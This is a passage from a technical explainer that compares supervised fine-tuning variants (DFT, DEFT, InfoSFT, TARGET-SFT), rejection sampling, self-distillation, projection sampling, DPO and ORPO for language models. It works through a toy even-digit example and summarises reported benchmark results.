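Sabbaghi and colleagues found that DFT's entropy fell almost to zero, as expected from its preference for a single answer. DFT had a lower pass@8 on MATH500 than SFT on all three models. On Llama-3.1-8B, DFT scored 29.6% and SFT scored 57.4%. A developer who plans to draw several samples or continue with reinforcement learning has good reason to be wary of DFT.

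### Separating errors from new material

Several variants try to reduce the weight of unlikely tokens without suppressing new material. DEFT, from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence*, weights the loss by $p_y^{\alpha}$ and recalculates the exponent at each position:

$$\alpha = \sum_v p_v^2.$$

This sum is close to 1 when the model puts almost all its probability on one token and small when it spreads the probability over many tokens. DEFT therefore behaves like DFT when the model is confident and like SFT when it is unsure. On the toy prompt, $\alpha$ is 0.285, so 8 gets a weight of 0.52 instead of DFT's 0.10. If the base model had given 2 a probability of 0.90 and every other digit 0.025, the weight of 8 would be only 0.05. DEFT thus protects the model's confident predictions from being changed, whether they are right or wrong.

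InfoSFT starts from an ideal rule. If the demonstrator's own probability for the observed token were known, the best update would bring the model's probability to that value and no further. In the group of a hundred people, 20% wrote 8, so a demonstration of 8 should raise its probability from 0.10 to 0.20. Sabbaghi and colleagues don't have these probabilities, so they replace them with a constant $\bar p$ of 0.93, which is roughly the average probability that models give to tokens in their own correct answers. The weight on each token is then

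$$w = p_y\left[\log\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}-\log\frac{p_y}{1-p_y}\right]_+,$$

where the plus sign means that negative values become zero. The weight peaks at a probability of about 0.57 and is zero above 0.93. The constant weakens the original idea, since it treats every demonstrated token as one that the demonstrator would almost always choose.

The numbers in the toy example show how strongly each method pushes up the demonstrated logit for each of four possible demonstrations. Learning rates can rescale a whole column, so only comparisons within a column matter.

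| Demonstration | Correct? | Base probability | SFT | DFT | DEFT | InfoSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| 3 | no | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 8 | yes | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 7 | no | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.26 |

In every column, the wrong answer 3 gets a stronger push than at least one right answer. All four methods calculate their weights from the model's probabilities, which contain no separate evidence about whether a demonstration is correct.

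The variants can still offer a better compromise. On the character-drawing puzzles, Wang and colleagues found that training Llama-3.1-8B with DFT's loss lowered the average similarity of its answers to the correct ones from 30% to 14%, while SFT raised it to 33% and DEFT to 46%. With Qwen2.5-7B, DEFT solved 43% of the puzzles exactly and SFT solved under 1%, but DEFT solved none with Qwen2.5-1.5B. In mathematics, DEFT scored about the same as DFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B (36.6% and 35.8%) and slightly lower on the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

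InfoSFT improved on both SFT and DFT in mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained with InfoSFT scored 66.2% on MATH500 under greedy decoding. Its pass@8 was 84.3%, compared with 81.1% for SFT and 77.0% for DFT.

But InfoSFT did less well when the demonstrations had an unfamiliar form. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, which begin with a special marker that the model hardly ever produced. On problems from AMC, a mathematics competition, SFT scored 52.4%, InfoSFT 47.5% and DFT 38.1%, against 43.7% before training. One epoch of SFT followed by one of InfoSFT scored 50.9%. That combination had the best pass@8 on AIME 2024, a harder competition, at 50.0% against 43.3% for two epochs of SFT, a difference of only two of the 30 problems.

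Li and colleagues point out that all these token-reweighting methods can shrink or enlarge the push towards a demonstrated token but can't reverse it, because their weights are never negative. Their alternative, SCALE, finishes ordinary SFT first and freezes the change it made to the model. It then learns where to weaken, reverse or strengthen that change by minimising the entropy of the model's predictions. SCALE beat DFT by 5.0, 6.1 and 1.9 points in mathematics on three Qwen models. Its training signal has no information about correctness either. According to Li and colleagues' analysis, lowering entropy helps when the model already favours the right answer and does harm when it favours a wrong one.

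### Adding a teacher's probabilities

TARGET-SFT, the method that Xie and colleagues propose, brings in outside information. It keeps DFT's trust of $p_y$ but fills the remainder with a blend of the model and a teacher $\pi_T$:

$$\tilde\pi(k) \propto \pi(k)^{1-\eta}\,\pi_T(k)^{\eta}.$$

The teacher is usually the instruction-tuned version of the same base model. It computes probabilities on the existing demonstrations, so nobody has to write or sample new responses.

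Suppose a teacher gives each even digit a probability of 0.32 and each odd digit 0.02. With $\eta = 0.5$, the first step raises the logit of 8 by 0.17, about twice as much as under DFT. It lowers the logit of 3 by 0.10 and that of 2 by 0.05, and leaves that of 4 almost unchanged. The logit that decreases most now belongs to a wrong answer, because the teacher gives right digits higher probabilities than wrong ones.

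Xie and colleagues compared TARGET-SFT with SFT, probability weighting and distillation, which here mixes the teacher's full distribution with the one-hot target in fixed proportions. TARGET-SFT had the best average in all ten combinations of model and dataset. Five of them were:

| Model and training data | SFT | Probability weighting | Distillation | TARGET-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, NuminaMath | 16.7% | 32.9% | 30.8% | 38.1% |
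| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, NuminaMath | 23.9% | 37.3% | 25.8% | 39.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, OpenR1 (mathematics) | 18.3% | 31.2% | 25.0% | 31.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical | 47.4% | 38.6% | 41.9% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | 40.4% | 47.4% | 50.2% | 52.7% |

The improvement over the best alternative ranges from 0.2 to 5.1 points in these five cases. Some of the improvement over SFT and probability weighting probably comes from the teacher's additional training. The adaptive trust also seems to help, since Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on OpenR1 scored 39.1% instead of 41.2% when Xie and colleagues gave the blend a constant weight of 0.5. These tests mostly sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which also favours methods that make the model's predictions more concentrated.

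### Strong priors, noisy labels and new knowledge

When the base model already gives most demonstrated tokens a high probability, reducing the weight of unlikely tokens is usually worth trying. DFT is the simplest choice if the product will use one answer per prompt. If the product will draw many samples, or if reinforcement learning comes next, the evidence is better for GEM and InfoSFT. The comparison with SFT should include the accuracy of the most likely answer, accuracy at a temperature of 1.0, and pass@k.

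When labels are noisy, probability-based weights protect the model only from errors to which it already assigns low probability. They do little about a common misconception, which may be as probable under the model as the truth. A reliable teacher can help with both kinds of error, but a teacher that also assigns the misconception high probability will reinforce it.

For new facts or an unfamiliar format, ordinary SFT is the safer starting point, and DFT is the worst choice of these methods. DEFT's puzzle results are promising, but they vary greatly between models. InfoSFT makes more sense as a second stage, once SFT has made the new material reasonably likely.

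Many datasets contain all three kinds of token, and an average probability can hide the mixture. A mathematics solution may consist mostly of familiar steps but open with a marker the model has never used. Before choosing a loss, a developer can score the demonstrations with the base model and read a sample of the tokens with a probability below 0.2. Reducing the weight of these tokens should help if they are mostly mistakes or arbitrary wording, but they need their full weight in the SFT loss if they are the facts or format the model is supposed to learn.

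## Training on the model's own correct outputs

The methods in the previous section keep someone else's text and change the target. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning does the reverse: it keeps the SFT loss but trains the model on text the model wrote itself. One round works like this:

1. The current model samples several responses to each prompt.
2. A verifier checks each response.
3. The developer discards the responses that fail.
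4. The model trains on the rest with ordinary cross-entropy.
5. The updated model starts the next round.

*Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) traces the name to Yuan and colleagues, who in 2023 trained on the correct solutions from a set of independent samples. Two other well-known versions, STaR and ReST-EM, repeat the cycle of sampling and training. According to *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), both refit the base model in each round on the latest correct responses.

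For the even-digit prompt, the verifier removes every 3 and 7, leaving samples of 2, 4 and 8 in the proportions 0.500, 0.375 and 0.125. One SFT step of size 1 on those proportions raises the logits of all three even digits and lowers those of both odd ones. The chance of a correct answer rises from 0.800 to 0.831, compared with 0.806 after the same step on the single demonstration 8. The loss still doesn't distinguish correct digits from incorrect ones, but the verifier has already removed the incorrect ones from the training data.

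### The closest distribution that is always correct

Filtering a model's samples also changes the model's distribution as little as possible. Shenfeld and colleagues, in *RL's Razor*, and Karan and colleagues both prove this.

Let $p$ be the base model's distribution for one prompt, and let $s$ be the total probability it gives to correct outputs. Discarding the wrong samples leaves the distribution $p_C$, where $p_C(y) = p(y)/s$ for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. Now take any distribution $q$ that is always correct. Since $p(y) = s\,p_C(y)$ wherever $q$ has any probability,

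$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{s\,p_C(y)} = D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_C) - \log s.$$

The term $-\log s$ is the same for every $q$. The other term is never negative, and it is zero only when $q = p_C$. So $p_C$ is the always-correct distribution closest to the base model, at a distance of $-\log s$.

For the toy prompt, the distances in nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) are:

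| Always-correct distribution | 2 | 4 | 8 | Distance from base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model restricted to correct outputs | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.223 |
| All even digits equally likely | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.376 |
| Always 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.916 |
| Always 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.303 |

SFT on the demonstration 8 moves the model toward the last row, which is about ten times as far from the base model as the first. This distance matters in practice because models that move further tend to forget more, as a later section explains.

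The result depends on the order of the arguments in the KL divergence. With the base model first, the divergence is infinite for every row, because the base model sometimes answers 3 or 7 and none of these distributions does. The result also describes the ideal training data, and a network trained on a finite sample of it may learn a different distribution. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeated rounds of sampling, filtering and fitting lead to the closest always-correct model, but only if each fit is almost exact and the set of possible models has a geometric property that neural networks generally lack.

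### What goes wrong when only the correct samples count

**Easy prompts dominate the training data.** Suppose the model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 5% of the time, and it attempts each problem 20 times. If only correct solutions are kept, the training data will contain, on average, 18 solutions to the easy problem and one to the hard problem. The hard problem gets half of the attempts but supplies only about 5% of the data. Training therefore concentrates on the problem where the model has the least room to improve. Keeping the same number of correct solutions per problem restores the balance, unless a problem has none, which happens 36% of the time for the hard problem in this example.

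Some evidence suggests that covering more hard problems helps. In *From Noise to Diversity* (2026), adding random embeddings to the input of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct made its samples more varied and produced correct solutions to more of the problems it rarely solved. A model trained on these solutions scored 1.66 points higher than one trained on solutions from ordinary sampling. The varied samples also gave a larger training set, so coverage may not explain the whole gain.

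**Filtering by final answer keeps wrong reasoning that reaches the right answer.** Suppose a model reasons soundly in 40% of its attempts at a question with four options, and otherwise reasons badly and guesses. A quarter of the bad attempts end in the right letter, so 55% of all attempts pass a verifier that checks only the final answer. If the model fits the remaining responses exactly, the probability of bad reasoning with a right answer rises from 0.15 to 0.27, growing by the same factor as the probability of sound reasoning.

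The filter still helps in this example, reducing the share of attempts with bad reasoning of any kind from 60% to 27%. But the model now gets this question right every time, while it would get new questions right about 80% of the time if it reasoned the same way there. Accuracy on the training prompts therefore overstates what the model has learned. The same kind of filter is common for text from stronger models. For their mathematics experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues sampled up to 16 solutions per problem from DeepSeek-R1 and kept one with the right final answer.

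**Variety shrinks over rounds.** The usual sign is that pass@1 rises while pass@k at large k stalls or falls. One cause is the limited number of samples. In the toy example, a batch of ten samples can easily miss 8. A model that fitted that batch exactly would never produce 8 in later rounds. Over enough rounds, chance would eliminate all but one of the even digits. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of self-distillation, describes the same pattern in models that train repeatedly on their own text, with rare outputs disappearing first. It also cites work by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, which found that the error stays bounded if the new text is added to the original data instead of replacing it.

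A model's correct answers can become less varied even with unlimited samples. A developer can fit each batch of correct samples closely, or take one small training step and sample again. Shenfeld and colleagues call the second method 1–0 REINFORCE because it gives correct responses a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of 0. On the toy prompt, the average first update raises the logit of 2 by 0.08 and that of 8 by only 0.02, since the model samples 2 four times as often. The lead of the answer 2 then grows with every batch. By the time accuracy reaches 99%, the probabilities of 2, 4 and 8 are about 0.73, 0.23 and 0.03, far from the 0.500, 0.375 and 0.125 of the closest correct distribution. With further training, the probability of 2 would approach 1.

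Sampling from the current model therefore doesn't automatically preserve the proportions among its right answers. This is consistent with the convergence proof, which requires a nearly exact fit in each round. A real network shares parameters across prompts, which could weaken or strengthen the drift in these proportions.

### Problems the model never solves

If the model never solves a problem, the filter leaves nothing to train on. In the formula for the closest correct distribution, $s$ is zero and $p_C$ doesn't exist. The difficulty starts well before that point: at a success rate of one in a thousand, 64 samples include a correct one only 6% of the time. (The failed attempts carry information too, which the section on scoring several outputs takes up.)

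A demonstration supplies the missing solution, but ordinary SFT on it brings back the problems of off-policy text. Several methods try to use outside information while keeping the training text close to what the model would write.

### A teacher that scores every token

In on-policy distillation, the student model samples a response, and a teacher model computes next-token probabilities at each position, given the student's prefix. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This resembles DAgger, with a model in place of the human demonstrator. If the loss is the forward KL from teacher to student, the logit gradient is again $p_k - Q_k$, with the teacher's probabilities as the target $Q$.

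If the teacher assigns 0.32 to each even digit and 0.02 to each odd one, as in the TARGET-SFT example, one step of size 1 raises the probability of 8 from 0.100 to 0.127 and the probability of a correct answer from 0.800 to 0.816. The update is the same whether the student sampled 8 or 3, because the sample only determines the prefixes, and the only prefix in a one-token response is the prompt. The student can therefore still learn from a problem on which every sample fails.

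Failed samples may even be the most useful ones. Robert and Qader describe a study that compared the distillation update at each token with an ideal update towards success. The teacher's signal helped mainly on responses that were going wrong, and was mostly noise when the student was already doing well.

The direction of the KL divergence also affects variety. Forward KL trains the student to cover all the continuations that are likely under the teacher, whereas reverse KL lets it concentrate on one of them. Robert and Qader describe an early comparison on translation, summarisation and arithmetic in which reverse KL gave the best performance and the lowest diversity, and forward KL gave the opposite.

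The obvious drawback is the need for a teacher, usually a larger model that has to run throughout training.

### The same model as teacher, with the demonstration in view

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the same model as student and teacher. They avoid the need for a larger model by giving the teacher more information. The student's prompt contains only the question, while the teacher's also contains a demonstration and an instruction to answer in its own words and include its thinking. The student writes a response, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's.

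Shenfeld and colleagues derive this method from the reverse KL but find that forward KL works best in practice. The teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's, so the teacher improves slowly during training.

They also show that the method amounts to reinforcement learning with the reward

$$r(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x, c) - \log \pi(y \mid x),$$

where $c$ is the demonstration. An output earns a positive reward if seeing the demonstration makes it more likely. Suppose the toy model has read the demonstration 8 and now gives 2, 4, 8, 3 and 7 probabilities of 0.27, 0.18, 0.50, 0.03 and 0.02. The reward is +1.61 for 8, −0.39 for 2 and −1.61 for 3. The model has taken 8 as an example of an even digit, so the right answer 2 loses far less than the wrong answer 3.

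This approach relies on the model drawing the right lesson from the demonstration. Shenfeld and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ToolAlpaca, a set of tasks that require choosing the correct call to a software tool. The model solved 42% of the tasks unaided and 100% as the teacher, when it was shown the relevant demonstration. The demonstration contained the answer, so the teacher could have copied it, but the researchers read 50 of its reasoning traces and found valid reasoning in all of them. The teacher was also closer to the base model (0.68 nats) than a model trained with SFT on the demonstrations was (1.26 nats).

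Smaller models are worse at learning from an example in the prompt. On their project page, Shenfeld and colleagues report that self-distillation scored below SFT at 3 billion parameters, but 4 points above it at 7 billion and 7 points above it at 14 billion.

#### When the teacher knows too much

A teacher can be right for reasons that the student has no way to learn. *PAST* (2026) proves this with a small example in which a response is a string of bits and is correct if all the bits are the same. The student picks every bit at random. The teacher sees the student's whole response and, at every position, predicts the student's last bit. A response written by the teacher would therefore always be correct. But at any earlier position, the student can't see its own last bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The teacher's predictions therefore average out to one half, which is what the student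 predicts already, so the student learns nothing from them.

*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the more general result that, with forward KL, the best the student can do is match the teacher's predictions averaged over all the extra information the teacher might have seen. The student can therefore absorb only the part of that information that it could have worked out from the question and its own text. The information is still valuable to a model that can see it. In the same paper, a 1.7-billion-parameter model continuing from failed partial attempts reached the right answer 77% of the time when shown the solution and 37% without it. An unrelated solution didn't help (32%), so the benefit came from the solution's content.

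This gap seems to hurt reasoning models most. A teacher given the answer is less likely to write "wait" or "maybe", so training makes the student less likely to hesitate and check its work. Robert and Qader cite relative losses of up to 17% in such models, although the same information helped ordinary instruction-tuned ones. They also cite an experiment on Qwen3-8B in which self-distillation raised pass@1 from 71.9% to 73.4% but lowered pass@16 from 83.6% to 78.5%. The demonstrations came from the student's own correct outputs, so common solutions appeared more often among them, and training made those solutions more common still.

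The student's results therefore depend on what the teacher is given. In one comparison in the review, the teacher was given either a full reference solution or a critique that copied the student's correct steps and rewrote only the wrong ones. The student scored 5.27 points higher with the critique. The full solution had changed the teacher's predictions throughout the response, including at steps the student had got right.

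Self-distillation needs far fewer sampled tokens than GRPO. In the original mathematics experiments, it sampled one response of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO sampled eight of up to 16,000 tokens each. A self-distillation training step can still take longer. Robert and Qader quote 20.6 seconds per step for self-distillation and 11.2 for GRPO on Qwen3-8B, in a comparison at equal budgets.

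### Rewriting expert solutions with projection sampling

Karan and colleagues keep the SFT loss unchanged and rewrite the demonstrations before training. Their target is $p_C$, the correct distribution closest to the model's own. Rejection sampling can also draw samples from $p_C$, but only for problems the model can already solve. Their method, projection sampling, starts from an expert's solution and moves it towards $p_C$ in small changes.

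It uses the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution by proposing changes and accepting only some of them. At each step, the program cuts the current response $y$ at a random point. The base model then sees the question, the expert's solution and the part before the cut, and writes a new continuation. The program accepts the resulting candidate $y'$ with probability

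$$A = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(y')}{p(y)} \cdot \frac{\kappa(y \mid y')}{\kappa(y' \mid y)}\right\}$$

and otherwise keeps $y$. Here $p$ is the probability that the base model gives a response when it sees only the question, and $\kappa(y' \mid y)$ is the probability of proposing $y'$ from $y$. A candidate that the base model finds more natural has a better chance of replacing the current response. The second fraction corrects for changes that are easier to propose in one direction than in the other.

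If the expert's answer is 8 and each proposal is equally likely to be any even digit, the two proposal probabilities cancel. A move from 8 to 2 is always accepted because 2 is more probable, while a move from 2 to 8 is accepted a quarter of the time (0.10/0.40). The distance from the base model falls from 2.303 nats to 0.376 after one step and 0.236 after two. The minimum possible distance is 0.223 nats.

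Karan and colleagues guarantee that the distance never increases from one step to the next if every proposal is correct. A Metropolis-Hastings step leaves $p_C$ unchanged, and applying the same random step to two distributions can't increase the KL divergence between them, so no step moves the data further from $p_C$. The distance to the base model differs from the distance to $p_C$ only by the constant $-\log s$, so it can't increase either.

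In their experiments, Karan and colleagues saved computation by simplifying this rule and accepting a candidate whenever the base model gave it a higher probability than the current response. The guarantee doesn't cover this shortcut. In the toy example, the distance falls to 0.229 after two steps but then rises towards 0.916, because the program can move from 8 to 4 or 2 but never back, so every response eventually becomes 2. In the chemistry data, the measured distance fell throughout the ten steps tested. Long responses leave much more room for improvement than a single digit does, but with more steps the shortcut could still make the responses less varied.

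#### How well the rewritten solutions taught

The experiments covered three tasks. The chemistry task had 1,800 training questions with solutions written by GPT-5, a stronger model. The mathematics task used the three hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems with written solutions. The medical task used 19,704 clinical questions with reference answers. The baselines were SFT on the original text, SFT on a single rewrite of it by the base model, and self-distillation.

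| Task and model | Base | SFT | Single rewrite | Self-distillation | Projection sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.3% | 61.8% | 61.3% | 61.8% | 66.0% |
| Chemistry, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 32.8% | 56.7% | 56.3% | 59.7% | 58.3% |
| Hard mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | 31.5% | 24.3% | – | 26.7% | 49.5% |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35.3% | 44.8% | 45.7% | 46.6% | 45.8% |

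In mathematics, SFT on the original solutions made the model worse, but SFT on versions of the same solutions rewritten by projection sampling improved it by 18 points, to 49.5%. Of the two reinforcement learning baselines, GRPO scored 45.7% and UFT, a variant that uses the expert solutions during sampling, scored 47.0%. Karan and colleagues tuned the SFT runs but ran both baselines with default settings, so the 2.5-point lead over UFT is not strong evidence that projection sampling is better. GRPO starting from the projection-sampling model reached the highest score, 54.5%.

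The paper reports a much larger lead over GRPO on MATH500, 58.2% against 31.3%, but that comparison looks less reliable. MATH500 comes from the same collection and includes easier problems, so the GRPO model, which solves 45.7% of the hard ones, should score higher on MATH500. A difference in answer format could explain the low score.

The differences between methods are small on chemistry and medicine. The 4.2-point lead on chemistry with Qwen amounts to about 25 of the 600 test questions, and self-distillation scored slightly higher in the other two rows.

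When Karan and colleagues trained Qwen on chemistry solutions rewritten to suit Olmo, accuracy fell to 57.3%, below plain SFT. The benefit therefore seems to depend on the text suiting the particular model, rather than on a general improvement in the solutions. The trained Olmo model also had a higher pass@k than the base model up to very large k, and it solved some problems that the base model never solved in any sample. The rewritten solutions had apparently kept some of the expert's information.

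Rewriting also introduced some errors. Between 94% and 96% of the rewritten responses still had the correct answer, but a correct answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. In one example from the paper, which asks for the molar weight of a compound based on oxane, the original solution correctly describes oxane as a six-membered ring. The rewritten version calls it a five-membered ring but still reaches the right formula and the right option.

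#### The cost of rewriting

Rewriting whole responses at every step would be slow, so the program builds each response in blocks of $B$ tokens and takes $N$ steps after adding each block. For a response of length $T$, this generates about

$$\frac{N\,T^2}{4B}$$

tokens. With the settings in the paper (10 steps, blocks of 32 tokens and a maximum length of 1,856), a full-length response takes about 270,000 tokens. A response of 400 tokens takes about 12,500, since the cost grows with the square of the length. The exact acceptance rule would also need an extra pass through the model at each step. The developer pays this cost only once per dataset, but has to pay it again for a different base model, as the experiment with Olmo's solutions shows.

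### Training on earlier versions of the model

In *TMS*, Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler way to get text close to the model's own, without a verifier. Their method, trajectory-mixed supervision, starts by saving ten versions of the model during an ordinary SFT run. Each version generates a response to every training prompt. The developer then returns to the base model and trains it with the SFT loss. The target is the original demonstration a quarter of the time, and otherwise a response from one of the ten versions, picked at random.

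The early versions still write much like the base model, while the later ones have learned more from the demonstrations. In the toy example, the early versions would contribute many 2s and 4s, and the later ones mostly 8s. The outputs would also include some 3s and 7s, because nothing removes wrong answers.

Khan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MATH and reported these results:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@100 |
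|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.1% | 62.0% |
| SFT | 62.4% | 66.0% |
| Trajectory-mixed supervision | 62.8% | 74.0% |
| GRPO | 63.5% | 73.9% |

Trajectory-mixed supervision matched SFT on a single attempt and GRPO on a hundred. It also kept more of the model's other abilities than SFT did, with 65.4% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, against 42.3% for SFT and 66.9% for the base model. It requires two training runs and ten sets of responses, but no reward. (The paper's instruction-following scores are weaker evidence, because Khan and colleagues measured them on the training set.)

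As another baseline, they trained the base model on its own outputs, which raised its MATH score to 57.1% but lowered its ARC-Challenge score to 51.4%. This result is harder to explain, because training on a model's own unfiltered samples should leave it unchanged on average, by the same identity that cancelled the rejected samples in linear SPIN. The change must have come from something else, such as filtering, low-temperature sampling, or repeated passes over a fixed set of responses. Training on text from the base model is therefore not enough to keep a model close to it, and a developer who tries any of these methods should measure the KL divergence from the base model after training.

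## Training on a preferred and a rejected output

Rejection sampling discards every output that fails the check. A developer can instead keep the failures and train the model to make them less likely. This adds the negative signal that SFT lacks, but it also creates a new problem, because the data doesn't determine which other outputs gain the probability that a bad output loses.

### Penalising unwanted tokens

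Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, used a negative signal to stop language models from repeating themselves. At each position, they chose a set $C$ of tokens to discourage and added a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_y - \alpha \sum_{c \in C} \log(1 - p_c).$$

The set $C$ contains the tokens that have already appeared in the passage, except the correct next token, so nobody has to label them. In a second version, the model writes a continuation, and the penalty applies to tokens that complete a repeated phrase.

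When a model trained on Wikipedia articles always picked the most likely word, 44% of the four-word sequences in its continuations were duplicates, compared with 0.6% in human text. The token-level penalty reduced this to 28%, and 1,500 further updates on the model's own continuations reduced it to 6%. The model predicted human text almost as well as before.

For one discouraged token $c$, the penalty lowers its logit by $\alpha p_c$ and raises the logit of every other token $k$ by $\alpha p_k p_c/(1-p_c)$. Both changes therefore shrink as the model assigns $c$ a lower probability, which matters for the methods that followed.

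### The DPO loss and its gradient

Preference methods compare whole responses. Each training example has a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. DPO measures how far the model has moved towards the first and away from the second, relative to a fixed reference model, which is usually the model after SFT:

$$m = \log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}.$$

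The loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta m)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Its gradient is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y^+\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y^-\mid x)\big].$$

The bracketed term raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The weight in front is close to $\beta$ when the model ranks the pair wrongly, equals $\beta/2$ at the start of training, and approaches zero once the model separates the pair well. This ranking is relative to the reference model, so the rejected response can still be the more probable of the two when the pair has almost stopped contributing to the gradient.

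The constant $\beta$ determines how quickly the weight shrinks as the margin $m$ grows. The weight falls from $\beta/2$ to $\beta/4$ when $m$ reaches 11 if $\beta$ is 0.1, but only when $m$ reaches about 1,100 if $\beta$ is 0.001. With a very small $\beta$, almost every pair keeps contributing to the updates throughout training.

### One pair and two logits

In the toy example, let 8 be the preferred answer and 3 the rejected one. As in linear SPIN, the softmax denominator cancels, leaving $z_8 - z_3$. With $\beta = 1$, one step of size 1 raises the logit of 8 by 0.5, lowers that of 3 by 0.5 and leaves the other three unchanged. The correct answers 2 and 4 each lose only about 0.002 of probability. The probability of a correct answer rises from 0.800 to 0.860, compared with 0.806 after an SFT step on 8.

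After 27 steps, 8 has a probability of 0.49, which SFT reached in two steps. But the even digits have a total probability of 0.953, compared with 0.849 under SFT, and 2 still has 0.27. The weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.018, so training has almost stopped. The improvement over SFT comes from one extra piece of information, that 3 is worse than 8. The wrong answer 7 still has a probability of 0.03 because no pair includes it.

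ORPO, the method from Hong and colleagues, adds the comparison to SFT, so it needs neither a reference model nor a separate SFT stage:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y^+)}{\text{odds}(y^-)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{1-P(y)}.$$

Here $\log P(y)$ is the average log-probability per token. (A long response has such a small total probability that its odds would be practically equal to that probability.) With $\lambda$ at 0.2, one of the values that Hong and colleagues used, the SFT term dominates the first toy step:

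| Update, step size 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 7 | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on 8 | −0.40 | −0.30 | +0.90 | −0.15 | −0.05 | 0.806 |
| SFT on 8, unlikelihood on 3 (α = 1) | −0.33 | −0.25 | +0.92 | −0.30 | −0.04 | 0.829 |
| ORPO, λ = 0.2 | −0.40 | −0.30 | +1.04 | −0.29 | −0.05 | 0.829 |
| DPO, β = 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.860 |

The columns for the digits give the changes in their logits. ORPO penalises 3 but keeps SFT's push against 2 and 4.

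ORPO did much better than DPO in one early comparison. Hong and colleagues trained Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The win rate was 48% after SFT, 51% after SFT and DPO, and 72% after ORPO. However, when they trained Llama-2 with SFT alone, or with SFT and DPO, the outputs were unusable for the evaluation. The baselines were probably not well tuned, so the gap is weak evidence about the losses themselves.

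### What happens after the first difference

The cancellation in DPO depends on the two responses having the same prefix. Suppose the prompt is "Give two even digits", the preferred response is "2 8" and the rejected one is "4 7". Both first digits follow the prompt alone, so only the logits of 2 and 4 change there. (The logit of 4 falls even though 4 is a right answer, because the pair contains no information about which digit was wrong.)

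The second digits follow different prefixes, so each has its own softmax. After "2", training raises the probability of 8 and lowers that of every other digit, as SFT does. After "4", it lowers the probability of 7, with no preferred digit to raise in its place. Two long responses usually diverge early, so most of their tokens also follow different prefixes. At each token of the rejected response after that point, the update is an SFT step in reverse, so the most likely alternatives are raised the most.

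### The squeezing effect

Suppose the model gives the second digit the base probabilities from the toy example. The table shows what happens when training pushes down one digit alone, leaving out the DPO weight:

| Update, step size 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| Push 7 down once | 0.457 | 0.310 | 0.085 | 0.133 | 0.015 |
| Push 7 down five times | 0.773 | 0.172 | 0.019 | 0.035 | 0.000 |
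| Push 2 down once | 0.228 | 0.421 | 0.115 | 0.181 | 0.055 |

After one push, the probability of 7 has fallen by 0.035, but the probability of 2 has risen by 0.057. The other 0.022 came from 3 and 8, which became less likely even though the update raised their logits, because it raised the logit of 2 by more. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect, and they prove for a simple softmax classifier that the most likely of the other tokens always gains probability.

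The effect is worst when the rejected token is already unlikely. Pushing down 2, the most probable digit, raises all the others, whereas pushing down 7 concentrates probability on 2, and the push hardly weakens as the probability of 7 approaches zero. The unlikelihood penalty has less of this problem because it would lower the logit of 7 by 0.05 instead of 0.95 in the first step.

In this example the squeezing happens to help because the most likely digit is correct. If the prompt is "Give one digit above 6", with the same base probabilities, one push against the wrong answer 3 lowers accuracy from 0.150 to 0.133 because most of the freed probability goes to 2, another wrong answer.

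#### Evidence from DPO runs

Ren and Sutherland repeated their probing experiment with DPO, using the same datasets and model families. The difference in likelihood between preferred and rejected responses grew, as intended. It also grew between rephrasings of the two, since those of preferred responses fell more slowly. But nearly all the responses they tracked became less likely, including the preferred ones and their rephrasings.

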